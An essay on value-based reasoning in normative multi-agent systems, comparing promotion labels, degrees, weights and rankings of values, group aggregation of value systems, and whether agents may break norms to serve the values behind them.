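In *Doing justice to rights and values* (2010), the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor gives a general reason to represent the degree to which an action promotes or demotes a value. He observes that some legal norms require a specific act or omission, while others set a goal. A constitution may forbid the police to detain anyone for more than 48 hours without a judge's warrant, and may also require the state to promote science and culture. The police either comply with the limit or they don't, but a state can promote culture to a greater or lesser extent. When two duties to perform specific acts conflict, one has to give way completely, whereas the best compromise between two conflicting goals usually neglects neither. Finding that compromise requires knowing how far each option serves each goal.

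Sometimes it is enough to know which option serves a goal better. In one of Sartor's examples, a regulator decides whether to keep street camera footage for a week or a year. A week is better for privacy, and if it gives the police enough time to check the footage, it is just as good for security. Keeping the footage for a year would then be irrational, because it would be worse for privacy and no better for security.

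Labels record changes from the current state, so if the city has kept no footage until now, both options promote security and demote privacy. The options therefore have the same labels, and no ranking of the two values can show that the longer period is a mistake.

Labels on whole plans also omit how often a plan demotes a value. In the model of Luo and colleagues, a robot that crosses the road dangerously five times gets the same label for safety (–) as a robot that does so once.

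Representing the degree to which a value is promoted or demoted does not necessarily require numbers. Sileno and Zurek point out that graded assessments may form only a partial ordering, in which some options are better than others and some are incomparable. Sartor doubts that numbers can sensibly be assigned in most constitutional cases, and his later paper *The Logic of Proportionality* treats the legal tests of suitability, necessity and proportionality as reasoning with non-numerical magnitudes.

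### When more stops being better

Wyner and colleagues object that the labels "promoted" and "demoted" leave out how well a value is already satisfied. They say one beer can promote happiness, but eight will not, because drinking that many leads to a hangover.

Labels can handle this example as it stands. The function δ depends on the states before and after a move, so a designer can give a + to drinking one beer and a – to drinking eight. If the states record how many beers John has had, the designer can also give the third beer an =, and John will have no reason to order it.

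But the designer has to work out in advance where John's happiness levels off, and the resulting label is ambiguous. An = can mean either that John is already happy enough or that the drink has nothing to do with his happiness. If his mood drops, another beer may be worth ordering while a glass of tap water still won't be, even though both were labelled =.

According to Sartor, the benefit of an increase generally depends on the starting point. Moving from a flat of 20 square metres to one of 40 usually matters a great deal, while moving from 200 to 220 matters much less. Someone who needs 2,000 calories a day will starve on 1,000, but gains no nutritional benefit from going from 3,000 to 4,000. Ten extra options noticeably increase the liberty of someone who has 100, but hardly increase the liberty of someone who has a million.

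Both moves to a larger flat get a + for space. Recording the size of the increase would not distinguish them either, because each move adds 20 square metres. The benefit of the extra space depends on the starting level, so a model that represents degrees of promotion also has to take that level into account, as Zurek and Mokkas do with their weight functions.

### Which fact explains the label

Wyner and colleagues also object that a label doesn't show which proposition is responsible for it. A + for happiness on Jane's move to Australia, for example, could be due to the money, the fame or both. If the employer kept the salary but dropped the publicity, the label wouldn't show whether the job would still make her happy.

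This criticism is fair for a model that only lists labels, such as the one in *Value-based Argumentation*, but not for the one in *States, Goals and Values*, where Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive the labels from rules. Jane's rule refers to success, which the model defines as being both rich and famous, so a program can work out that the + disappears if the job no longer makes her famous.

The rules are less helpful when two facts affect the same value in opposite ways. If Jane accepts both her own rule and Mary's, the priority between the two rules gives the same label whether the separation lasts a month or ten years.

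### Small gains and large losses

The same problem arises between values. Suppose one speed-camera scheme would save one life in ten years, and another, equally intrusive, would save a hundred lives every year. If we ignore cost, both promote life and demote freedom. A government that ranks life above freedom should adopt either scheme, and one that ranks freedom above life should reject both. Many people would accept the second scheme and reject the first, but neither ranking allows that choice.

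Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that an agent could first consider whether an action avoids a loss and use its ranking of values only to break ties. A loss-averse Mary would then turn down the job even if she preferred money to happiness, because losing happiness would count for more than gaining money. This rule may describe some people well, but it gives every loss priority over every gain. If doing nothing counts as the status quo, the government would have to reject both camera schemes.

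Sartor considers one option better than another if its advantages under some values outweigh its disadvantages under the rest. The weight of an advantage depends on the importance of the value, the size of the difference and the starting level. He admits that this is of little help to a decision-maker, who still has to establish all three. But labels that record only whether a value is promoted or demoted leave out the size of the difference and the starting level.

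### Adding finer values

Bench-Capon and Modgil, citing Sartor, concede that degrees might be desirable. They keep the simpler labels because there is no agreed method and because degrees would not affect their general principle that agents should be able to reason with values. They also doubt that quantitative calculation can resolve complex moral dilemmas, although they accept that a complete model may have to combine quantitative and qualitative reasoning.

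The general principle survives because an agent can argue from degrees as well as from labels, but its conclusions may change. For example, the grasshopper that prefers pleasure to life would get a clear answer if it could compare a summer of singing with a winter feast. The lack of an agreed method is also a better reason for avoiding a particular formula than for ignoring how much a value is promoted or demoted. Even without a theory of aggregation, we can see that keeping footage for a week is better for privacy than keeping it for a year.

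The defenders often make up for the missing degrees by adding values. Bench-Capon and Modgil split pleasure into bodily pleasure, culture and frivolity. They base the split on John Stuart Mill's view that some pleasures are of a higher kind, against Jeremy Bentham's claim that the game of push-pin is worth as much as music and poetry. The split makes it possible to rank an evening of music above an evening of idling, but it distinguishes kinds of pleasure and not amounts, so an evening of music and a lifetime of it still get the same + for culture. The farmer's separate value for rowing something back across the river is closer to a degree, because it represents a smaller setback to progress.

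Atkinson and Bench-Capon come closest to using degrees in their model of the ultimatum game. They say that a player's share promotes money to different degrees, whereas an offer either promotes equality or doesn't. Since the labels cannot express degrees, the model sorts offers into groups. An offer may be more than half, exactly half, less than half but acceptable to the other player, or so low that it insults them.

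These groups work well for the player who has to accept or refuse, but are less useful to the player making the offer. If the other player feels insulted by anything below 30 percent, offers of 31 and 49 percent have the same labels. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the size of the offer will depend on how much the player making it values the other's wealth and happiness. A ranking doesn't show how much a player values something, only which values matter more than others.

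### Maximisers and satisficers

To deal with satiation, Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish two attitudes towards a value. A maximiser always wants more of it, while a satisficer wants it only up to a threshold. Their example is an employee who can work longer hours for more money and less leisure. The states record the hours worked, the free time and the hourly rate, and income is the hours multiplied by the rate. The labels then follow from rules:

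| Label | Maximiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|
| + | the amount rises | the amount rises from below the threshold |
| – | the amount falls | the amount falls and ends below the threshold |
| = | anything else | anything else |

An employee can maximise one value and satisfice the other. In the paper, the employee starts with eight hours at a rate of 10, for an income of 80. Suppose the employer offers two more hours. Someone who needs an income of only 70, and who would still have enough free time, gets an = for both values and has no reason to accept. A money maximiser gets a + for money and accepts if the extra hours leave enough free time.

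With these thresholds, an employer might get more overtime by paying less. If the rate rises to 12, the person who needs 70 still has no reason to work longer. Anyone who needs 70 but wants as much leisure as possible could cut their hours to six and earn 72. If the rate falls to 8, eight hours bring in only 64, so the extra hours now promote money. Atkinson and Bench-Capon compare this to a Giffen good, a product that people buy more of when its price rises. The classic case is a poor household that buys more bread when bread becomes more expensive, because it can no longer afford ham.

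This answers much of the objection about beer. If one beer is enough for John, a satisficer's rule labels the second beer =, and it labels the eighth – if the hangover lowers his happiness below the threshold. The designer has to provide a measure of happiness and a threshold, but no longer has to set each label by hand.

Wyner and colleagues reply that maximisers and satisficers are "very complex", and that it is problematic to express with them that a value need not exceed the necessary level. The complexity seems exaggerated, at least for the rules themselves. Each value needs two rules and at most one threshold, whereas their own value filter needs a limit for each value and a weight for every proposition under every value.

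Combining the rules with a ranking of values is more complicated. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish eight kinds of employee by their attitudes to money and leisure and by which of the two they prefer. They also assume that nobody will drop below a threshold they have reached for one value to promote another, even one they prefer, so the ranking often makes no difference to what the employee does.

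The second criticism is stronger. For a satisficer with an income of 30 and a threshold of 70, a rise to 40, 70 or 200 is labelled + in each case. The label doesn't show whether the new income falls below, meets or far exceeds the threshold.

The rules also don't solve the problem of size, because the agent chooses using labels that leave out the exact figures contained in the states. For a person who maximises both values, an offer of extra work gets a + for money and a – for leisure, whether it is for one hour or six. They therefore accept either offer if money ranks first and refuse both if leisure does.

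### Encoding degrees as several values

A designer could apply the idea behind the farmer's extra value systematically. If an option can serve or harm a value to any of k degrees, the designer replaces that value with k new ones. With two degrees, the new values could be "at least slightly served" and "at least well served". An option that serves the original value well gets a + for both, and one that serves it slightly gets a + for the first and an = for the second. Harm works the same way, with – in place of +. The k new values can represent all 2k + 1 grades, including the neutral one.

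In the litter example, the effects on civility come in three sizes (0.4, 0.5 and 1) and those on timeliness in two (0.5 and 1). Five new values therefore replace the original two:

| Norm | Civility, 0.4 or more | Civility, 0.5 or more | Civility, 1 | Timeliness, 0.5 or more | Timeliness, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | + | = | = | – | = |
| Must clean up all visible litter | + | + | = | – | – |
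| May kick litter aside | – | – | – | + | + |

The two duties now have different labels. To choose between them, the regulator can go down the ranking to the first value on which they differ. "Civility, 0.5 or more" favours the wider duty, and "timeliness, 1" favours the narrower one, so the choice depends on which ranks higher.

If the regulator keeps all three civility values above both timeliness values, the wider duty wins, contrary to the scores. To get the narrower duty, the regulator has to mix the two groups. One suitable ranking is:

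1. Civility, 1
2. Timeliness, 1
3. Civility, 0.5 or more
4. Civility, 0.4 or more
5. Timeliness, 0.5 or more

The narrower duty now comes first, followed by no norm, the wider duty and the permission to kick litter aside. This matches the scores, except that the wider duty and no norm were tied there. The new ranking can express that the largest effects on time matter more than moderate effects on civility, which "civility before timeliness" could not. In the speed camera example, a government could similarly rank "saving many lives" above freedom and "saving at least one life" below it, and so adopt only the scheme that saves a hundred lives a year.

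Labels can therefore represent the size of an effect, but they require many more values. Ten values with ten steps each become a hundred values, and every move needs a hundred labels instead of ten. The ranking also becomes harder to choose. Two values have two possible strict rankings, and one comparison is enough to choose between them. If each value has ten steps, and larger effects on a value always rank above smaller ones, there are 184,756 possible rankings. Finding the right one can take 19 comparisons, such as whether a large loss of time matters more than a moderate gain in civility. Treating losses as more serious than gains of the same size would require separate values for losses and gains, which doubles the number of values.

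The encoding also loses the main practical advantage of labels, which is that people can supply them without judging amounts. Somebody now has to decide which step each effect reaches, just as they would with an ordered scale of degrees. Sileno and Zurek similarly argue that a program can look for the best option by checking a series of thresholds, but that this doesn't make the two representations equally suitable in practice.

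A model with labels must round amounts that vary continuously, however many steps it has, because a finite set of n values allows at most 3ⁿ combinations of labels. The rounding is rarely a serious problem, since a designer can add steps wherever the differences matter.

A more important limit is that a ranking applied from the top down can't represent lower-ranked values jointly outweighing a higher-ranked one. Suppose a regulator would rather improve safety than either privacy or quiet alone, but would rather improve privacy and quiet together than safety. The preferences for safety over each of the others require it to rank above both, so a regulator following the ranking would always choose safety, even over privacy and quiet together. Splitting the values into steps doesn't help if each value can change by only one amount.

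The regulator could add a value for "privacy and quiet together" and rank it first, but ten values have 1,013 combinations of two or more. It is far simpler to use weights. If safety has a weight of 3 and privacy and quiet have 2 each, the pair outweighs safety by 4 to 3, provided the regulator is willing to measure all three on the same scale.

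## Whether different values can be weighed on one scale

Giving safety a weight of 3 and privacy and quiet a weight of 2 each ranks safety above the other two values and also implies that some amount of quiet makes up for a given loss of safety. When options serve different values, an agent can use degrees of promotion to choose between them only if it has such an exchange rate or a rule that works without one. Some philosophers doubt that every pair of values has an exchange rate, and people who accept the idea may still disagree about the rate.

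### Orders, rankings and weights

Formal models compare the importance of values in four main ways:

| Structure | Can values tie? | Can a pair be left unranked? | Does it record how much more one value matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| total order | no | no | no |
| ranking with ties | yes | no | no |
| partial order | no | yes | no |
| numerical weights | yes | no | yes |

A model that leaves privacy and quiet unranked contains no comparison between them, which is different from a tie, where they matter equally.

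Bench-Capon and Modgil rank eight values in a total order, from life down to frivolity. A total order suits value-based argumentation, which may give no verdict when values are unranked. Serramia and colleagues used a partial order in 2018 but changed to a ranking with ties in 2023, explaining that a partial order would force them to make arbitrary assumptions about unrelated values. Their method gives every value a number, and an unranked value has no obvious place in the sequence 1, 2, 4.

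Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, give each pair of values a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. An agent might prefer environmental protection to economic development with a grade of 0.75. These grades are more flexible than weights because the definition allows an agent to prefer value A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of weights could reproduce. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, use ordinary weights that add up to 1. In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing, and one of them gives safety a weight of 0.6 and power and tradition 0.2 each.

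### How the choice of numbers decides the outcome

The litter example shows that the result can depend heavily on how a ranking is converted into numbers. Serramia and colleagues give timeliness a relevance of 1 and civility a relevance of 2. Their paper does not include the following calculation, which keeps timeliness at 1 but replaces the 2 with a variable, r. The narrower duty to clean scores 0.4r – 0.5, the wider duty 0.5r – 1, and the permission to kick litter aside 1 – r.

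| r | Narrower duty | Wider duty | Permission to kick | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | –0.06 | –0.45 | –0.1 | no norm |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | –1 | narrower duty |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | –4 | either duty |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3 | –7 | wider duty |

Civility ranks above timeliness in every row, yet the regulator should enact nothing if r is below 1.25, the narrower duty if r is between 1.25 and 5, and the wider duty if r is above 5. Compared with the narrower duty, the wider one adds 0.1 to civility and takes 0.5 from timeliness, so it is worth having only if a unit of civility is worth more than five units of timeliness, and the ranking doesn't show whether it is.

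Because the relevance number doubles at each rank, adding unrelated values can change which norm is chosen. Suppose the regulator adds privacy and quiet to its list of values and ranks them between civility and timeliness. Civility's relevance rises from 2 to 8, and the wider duty replaces the narrower one, even though none of the litter norms affects privacy or quiet and the regulator has learned nothing new about litter.

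Relevance numbers also mean nothing until someone fixes the units of the degrees. Halving every degree for timeliness would change the choice in the same way as doubling civility's relevance. The regulator therefore has to know what a loss of 0.5 in timeliness amounts to, perhaps in minutes, before asking whether civility matters twice as much as timeliness.

### Incommensurability and parity

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist may think neither career is better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice. Many people would say that it doesn't, so the careers were not equally good.

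This is a problem for any method that gives each option a single total. Any two totals are either equal or one is greater, so the totals must misrepresent at least one of these comparisons. A partial order can represent them all by ranking the better-paid legal career above the worse-paid one and leaving both unranked against music.

Raz also argues that part of holding some values is refusing to trade them away. Someone who would give up a friend's company for enough money doesn't value friendship as friends do. If Raz is right, a program that assigns friendship a price misrepresents its value, however carefully the designer chose the price.

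Ruth Chang, another philosopher, agrees that such options are neither equal nor ranked, but denies that they are incomparable. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo as creative artists. Mozart is clearly better than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, that starts with the bad sculptor and ends with Michelangelo. It seems implausible that one small improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Chang says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome instead attributes such cases to vagueness in the phrase "better than". On his view, small improvements could gradually make the comparison indeterminate.

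A gap in a partial order could stand for any of these, or for a comparison that nobody has made yet. A designer would want an agent to respond differently in each case. If the comparison is merely missing, for example, the agent could ask a person. Gaps can also let an agent end up worse off through a series of choices that each look permissible. It could exchange the better-paid legal career for music, since neither is better, and then music for the worse-paid legal career for the same reason. To prevent this, it would have to remember which options it had given up.

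### Whether choices reveal a scale anyway

Defenders of weights can reply that everyone who chooses makes trade-offs, whether or not they admit it. A government that refuses to spend another million on road safety has in effect limited what it will pay to save a life. Likewise, a regulator who accepts the degrees in the litter example and enacts the narrower duty is implicitly weighting civility between 1.25 and 5 times as heavily as timeliness. It seems better to state such a number openly, so that people can criticise it.

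*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) builds this idea into its definitions. It treats an agent's value system as an ordering of the options themselves, derived from how they rank under each value. A function represents this ordering by combining each option's alignment with the separate values. The ordering allows ties, but the definition assumes that the agent can compare any two options, which Raz denies.

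The reply shows that weights can often describe choices, but not that the weights guided or justified those choices. For example, a person who chooses between two careers by tossing a coin has not learned their relative worth. The regulator might also choose the wider duty next year given the same facts, and no fixed weight would fit both decisions.

A regulator can use weights without claiming to know them exactly. If it is confident that civility counts between two and four times as much as timeliness, the narrower duty is better throughout that range. If the range is three to seven, the two duties remain unranked, though both are better than no norm. Using a rough exchange rate therefore produces a partial ordering of the norms. To rank the two duties, the regulator only needs to find out whether the rate is above or below five. Sileno and Zurek are similarly cautious, saying that optimisation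 can combine assessments under several values where suitable numbers and a rule for aggregating them are available.

### Lex-cel and anti-lex-cel

The qualitative method that Serramia and colleagues published in 2020 avoids exchange rates altogether. It combines two functions. Lex-cel, short for "lexicographic excellence", comes from a 2019 paper by Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti and produces a ranking of single norms. Anti-lex-cel turns this into a ranking of norm systems. Serramia Amoros (2021), in *Value-aligned norm selection*, a doctoral thesis, sets out both in detail:

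1. Group the values into classes, with tied values in the same class and the most preferred class first.
2. For each norm, list how many values it promotes in each class.
3. Compare two norms' lists from the left. The first entry on which they differ decides which norm ranks higher, and norms with identical lists tie.
4. Group the norms into classes in the same way, and list how many norms each norm system has in each class.
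5. Compare these lists from the left too, and choose the highest-ranked system without clashing or redundant norms.

Three of the thesis's four norms for an airport border are enough to show the method. The first permits everyone to cross freely, the second forbids staff to scan baggage, and the third obliges passengers to show a passport. The first two promote free movement, and the third promotes safety. Free crossing and the passport rule are incompatible.

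If free movement ranks above safety, the lists for the three norms are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Free crossing and the ban on scanning therefore tie for first place, and the passport rule comes last. A system with all three norms would have the list (2, 1), but it contains a clash. The next best is free crossing with the ban on scanning, at (2, 0), which beats the ban with the passport rule, at (1, 1). Other rankings of the values give other results:

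| Ranking of the values | Ranking of the norms | Best norm system |
|---|---|---|
| free movement first | free crossing and no scanning tie, then passports | free crossing, no scanning |
| safety first | passports, then free crossing and no scanning tie | passports, no scanning |
| tie | all three tie | either of the two systems above |

Serramia Amoros proves that anti-lex-cel is the only way of ranking norm systems with all of these properties:

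- Systems with a single norm rank in the same order as the norms themselves.
- The names of the norms make no difference.
- If one system is at least as good as another, adding norms to it makes it strictly better.
- If one system is better than another, it stays better when the other gains norms that each rank below all of its own.

The last property prevents many minor norms from outweighing an important one. Anyone who thinks enough small benefits can outweigh a large one will reject this property, so the proof doesn't settle whether values can compensate for one another. Serramia Amoros acknowledges that the method rewards excellence, that a decision-maker might care more about avoiding bad choices, and that the method's suitability depends on context.

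To find the best system efficiently, a program still converts the norm ranking into numbers. With free movement first, the passport rule gets 1 and the other two norms get 2 each. The exact values don't affect the result, because any numbers that stop lower-ranked norms from adding up to a higher-ranked one would lead to the same system. By contrast, changing the relevance numbers changes which litter norms are selected.

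### Ranking norms that also do harm

Anti-lex-cel on its own assumes that adding a norm is always good, which is reasonable only if norms do no harm. Serramia Amoros therefore adds a version of lex-cel with labels such as "high promotion", "promotion", "neutral", "demotion" and "high demotion". Within each class of values, it subtracts the number of high demotions from the number of high promotions and compares norms by the result. If the results are equal, it does the same with the weaker labels, then moves to the next class. It discards any norm that ranks no higher than an entirely neutral one.

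The thesis tests this on hospital admissions, with the right to life ranked above austerity. Two of the four candidate norms deny care, to everybody or to the elderly, and the method discards both because they strongly demote the right to life. The other two compare as follows:

| Norm | Right to life | Austerity | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| admit everybody | high promotion (1) | high demotion (–1) | 1 × 2 – 1 = 1 |
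| admit the young | promotion (0.7) | demotion (–0.2) | 0.7 × 2 – 0.2 = 1.2 |

The qualitative method's labels favour admitting everybody, while the numerical method, with relevance numbers of 2 and 1, selects the norm that covers only the young. Serramia Amoros takes this as evidence for the qualitative method, because the numerical one allows saving money to outweigh medical care for older people.

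The example is a weaker objection to numerical weights than it seems. If the right to life had a relevance of 3, admitting everybody would score 2 and admitting only the young would score 1.9; the result changes at a relevance of about 2.67. A hospital that finds the original result unacceptable therefore has a reason to give the right to life a higher relevance, but not necessarily to stop using numerical weights.

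The labels don't entirely avoid comparisons between values either. If two values tie, a high promotion of one cancels a high demotion of the other, which treats the two effects as equal in size. The result also depends on where the boundaries between labels are set. In the litter example, if civility effects of 0.4 and 0.5 both count as "promotion", the narrower duty wins because it wastes less time. If 0.5 counts as "high promotion", the wider duty wins, however much time it wastes.

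### When the priority depends on the case

All of these methods keep the importance of a value fixed from one choice to the next. But someone may usually rank good coffee above a short walk and reverse the order when the café is far away. A conditional ordering can represent this by comparing whole combinations of effects.

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues develop a way for software agents to explain their behaviour to people in terms of what the agents value. In the coffee example, each option has a grade for quality (very good, good or bad), cost (none, low or high) and distance (none, low, medium or high). An agent could follow two rules: if both places are at most a medium distance away, go where the coffee is better, and otherwise go to the nearer one. These rules don't require anyone to decide how many metres a better cup is worth, and the rule that applied also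 explains the choice. However, there are 36 combinations of grades, and the two rules don't cover a choice between two equally good cafés with different prices. Rules written separately can also contradict each other or produce circular preferences.

Judges face a similar problem when constitutional principles conflict, because they usually don't want to rank one principle above another in every case. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposes that they use the grades light, moderate and serious to rate both how much a measure interferes with one principle and how important it is to satisfy the other. In his example, a duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets is justified because it interferes only lightly with producers' freedom to practise their trade, while the health risks of smoking are serious. A total ban on tobacco would interfere much more with that freedom, so health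 might not prevail so easily.

Alexy later turned the grades into the numbers 1, 2 and 4 and divided one side by the other. His formula also includes the general importance of each principle and how reliable the evidence is. Even without numbers, the approach works only if "serious" means roughly the same for freedom as for health. The grades form a common three-step scale, which is coarse enough for judges to use but often produces ties.

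### Combining the values of different people

Even if each person has a clear exchange rate, a group still needs a way to combine them. Lera-Leri and colleagues look for a consensus that is as close as possible to the members' own value systems. If Pᵢ[j, k] is how strongly member i prefers value j to value k, wᵢ is the member's influence and P is the consensus, they minimise

(Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼₖ |Pᵢ[j, k] – P[j, k]|ᵖ)^(1/p)

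They combine the members' judgements of actions in the same way. The exponent p determines how much weight the method gives to large disagreements. At p = 1 it minimises the total disagreement, an approach they call utilitarian. At p = 2 the consensus is the weighted average. As p approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement counts, an approach they call egalitarian.

They apply the method to 34 countries, using the survey questions on religion, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce that Serramia and colleagues later used for three countries. A preference above 0.5 puts religiosity before permissiveness, and a positive judgement means approval:

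| | Utilitarian, equal influence | Utilitarian, influence by population | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Religiosity's judgement of adoption | –0.288 | 0.007 | –0.158 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | –0.054 | 0.187 | –0.077 |
| Religiosity's judgement of divorce | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Permissiveness's judgement of divorce | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

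Weighting countries by population ranks permissiveness first and makes both judgements of adoption positive, because Germany, France and Britain have more influence. In the egalitarian case, population makes no difference because the weights drop out of the formula.

The egalitarian preference of 0.580 is halfway between those of Georgia (0.94) and the Czech Republic (0.22). The preferences of the other 32 countries could take any values between these two without affecting it. This is a peculiar form of equality because it protects the countries with the most extreme views, whatever those views are.

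The utilitarian result with equal influence also doesn't establish which value comes first. Half of the countries have a preference of 0.48 or lower and the other half 0.51 or higher, so any number between 0.48 and 0.51 minimises the total disagreement. The published figure of 0.504 puts religiosity first, but 0.49 would minimise disagreement equally well and put permissiveness first.

Adding up disagreements assumes that a difference of 0.1 matters equally to every member. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) raises a related objection, that adding up the utilities of different groups requires comparisons between groups that are hard to justify in advance. It considers the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities instead. Suppose one policy gives two groups utilities of 10 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. The first policy has the higher sum (11 against 10), but the second has the higher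 product (25 against 10). If the second group reported its utilities on a scale ten times as large, the sums would be 20 and 55, so the second policy would now have the higher sum. The products would be 100 and 250, which still favours the second policy. Multiplication removes the need for a common unit, but it still needs a meaningful zero and doesn't work well with negative numbers.

A single consensus may also represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let each member state how far a shared value system may differ from their own. Members within one another's limits form links and gradually adjust towards a shared position, so several groups can emerge, each with its own agreement. On the European data, the strictest of the limits they tested produced 11 groups, a middle setting two and a looser one a single group. With two groups, most of Eastern Europe joined Italy and Portugal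 on the side of religiosity, and mainly Western European countries favoured permissiveness. (The paper attributes the more favourable judgements of divorce and adoption to the religious group, but the countries' own figures point the other way, so the labels are probably swapped.)

They also used data from 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The middle setting produced eight groups. Of the six policies, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first under one group's agreed value system and last under another's. Members were generally closer to their group's agreement than to a single consensus, as expected when people with similar values are grouped together. The municipality could adopt different policies in different areas, as Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest, if the groups live apart. For a decision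 that applies to everyone, it would still have to weigh the eight agreements against one another.

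## Whether obligations should be derived from values or kept separate

A community that agrees on how to weigh its values still has to decide how much authority its norms have. A norm that usually promotes safety may sometimes require something dangerous. Bench-Capon and Modgil would let an agent in that position go back to the values and break the norm. Sileno and Zurek treat norms as limits within which agents pursue their values. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (not Bengt Hansson, who ranked worlds to solve Chisholm's puzzle) finds that "ought" and "better" are closely linked, but that neither can replace the other.

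### Breaking a norm for the sake of its values

Bench-Capon and Modgil take their view of norms from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. According to Hare, wise people think hard about an important moral question and then condense the answer into a fairly general rule, so they needn't repeat the work each time. But nobody can foresee every case, so an agent needs to be able to redo the original reasoning when the rule gives a bad result.

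Regimentation prevents agents from breaking a norm even when breaking it would serve the norm's purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of a park with bollards that keep vehicles out. A designer can prove that no vehicle will ever get in. But if someone has a heart attack in the middle of the park, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, and so endanger the park users they were meant to protect. Some theorists wouldn't call such a barrier a norm, because nobody can violate it.

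Sanctions discourage agents from violating norms even when a violation is justified. An enforcer could waive the penalty in such cases, but Bench-Capon and Modgil's *When and How to Violate Norms* points out that this works only if the enforcer agrees that the violation was justified. The paper cites Gandhi and Mandela as dissidents whose authorities did not agree.

An agent that breaks a norm can also improve it by recording the features that justified the violation as an exception for future cases. American courts developed the car exception to constitutional limits on searches in much the same way.

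### The road traffic example

British law requires drivers to keep left, which prevents collisions and so promotes both progress and safety. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's example, a car approaches a stationary obstruction, such as a parked van, while another car comes the other way in the opposite lane. They label this state 2100, meaning that the obstruction is stationary (2), the oncoming car can stop safely (1), the first car can too (0), and no collision has occurred (0).

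Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 joint actions. The values are each driver's progress, each driver's safety and the safety of pedestrians, who are at risk whenever either car mounts the pavement. The other main effects are:

| First car | Keeps left? | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| continues or slows down | yes | does anything | own progress and safety |
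| stops | yes | does anything | own progress |
| changes lane | no | continues or slows down | both drivers' progress and safety |
| changes lane | no | stops | oncoming driver's progress |
| changes lane | no | changes lane | oncoming driver's progress and safety |

Every way of keeping left demotes at least one value that the norm is meant to promote. Changing lane would delay the oncoming driver if that driver stopped, but would cause a head-on collision if the driver carried on. A car that ranks safety first should therefore stop. One that ranks its own progress above everyone's safety should change lane and rely on the oncoming driver to stop.

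If there is no oncoming car, even the car that ranks safety first should break the norm, because changing lane demotes no value and stopping still demotes progress. Mounting the pavement would also get the car past the van, but there might be pedestrians. The ranking therefore determines which way of violating the norm the car should choose.

A legislator could foresee a parked van and easily write an exception for it. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately ignore whether the law already has one. Their argument depends on situations that nobody listed in advance, where the agent may lack a model of the situation as well as a suitable norm. It has to build that model with the right actions, outcomes and labels. For example, an agent that doesn't recognise a heart attack cannot work out that it should let an ambulance through.

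The agent also needs an acceptable ranking of values. One condition, from earlier work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, is that an agent must not put a minor value of its own above a more important value of someone else. This excludes the reckless driver, assuming that safety matters more than progress. Court decisions and moral stories can provide further guidance. Bench-Capon and Modgil don't propose learning from large sets of cases, because that finds well-supported rules and they are interested in exceptions.

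Several rankings may remain acceptable. Suppose the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for a summer of singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant could keep its promise and starve, or break it and let the grasshopper starve. Bench-Capon and Modgil think either choice can be justified, and they quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may take another's property.

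They suggest that some diversity among agents may be welcome. On a road, though, it could be dangerous. If cars differ on when to cross into the opposite lane, other drivers cannot predict what they will do, and norms exist partly to help people predict one another.

### Norms as limits on the pursuit of values

Sileno and Zurek keep norms and values separate by treating norms as constraints to satisfy and values as objectives to maximise in an agent's decision. In their formalisation, each norm takes a state s and an action a and returns "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligatory", or nothing if it doesn't apply. Together, the norms determine an acceptable region, AR, which contains every state-action pair that complies. The agent's conduct is either inside this region or outside it, with no degrees of compliance.

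A value is a function v that gives each pair a number. In state s, the agent chooses

a*(s) = the action a that maximises v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

If there are several values, the agent first combines them into one function. At one extreme, the region contains every action, and the agent is a pure consequentialist. At the other, v is always 0, so the agent cares only about compliance and any action in the region is acceptable.

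If the acceptable region includes whatever is not forbidden, it can include violations of an obligation. For example, if a norm obliges drivers to stop at a red light and no norm mentions driving on, driving on counts as acceptable. To prevent this, the logic has to treat an obligation as a prohibition of the alternatives.

This architecture makes agents easier to monitor. Observers can often check conduct immediately, while its consequences may be delayed, uncertain or hard to attribute to anyone. For example, other road users can see which side of the road a car is on, but not how it ranks safety and progress. Sileno and Zurek add that people can use visible compliance to tell who belongs to their group.

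Norms may rule out high-value behaviour. They may also fail to promote the values they are meant to serve, or be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date. Somebody therefore has to keep assessing the norms, separately from checking whether agents comply with them.

### Law as a set of minimum levels

A designer can turn a value into a norm by obliging the agent to take the best action. Sileno and Zurek also describe a looser norm, which forbids every action whose value falls below a threshold. They see law mainly as norms of this second kind, saying that it "compiles out" the minimum levels of value expected of members of society. A speed limit, for example, turns a minimum level of road safety into a number that a police officer can check.

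A threshold loses information, as does an obligation to take the best action. An agent that knows only the norm cannot tell which permitted action is best, or how far a forbidden one falls below the threshold. It also adapts less well than an agent with a value function, which can revise its estimates when it observes the results of its actions. If ice makes 50 km/h dangerous, a driver who cares about safety will slow down, but a limit of 50 km/h still permits that speed unless it includes a condition about ice.

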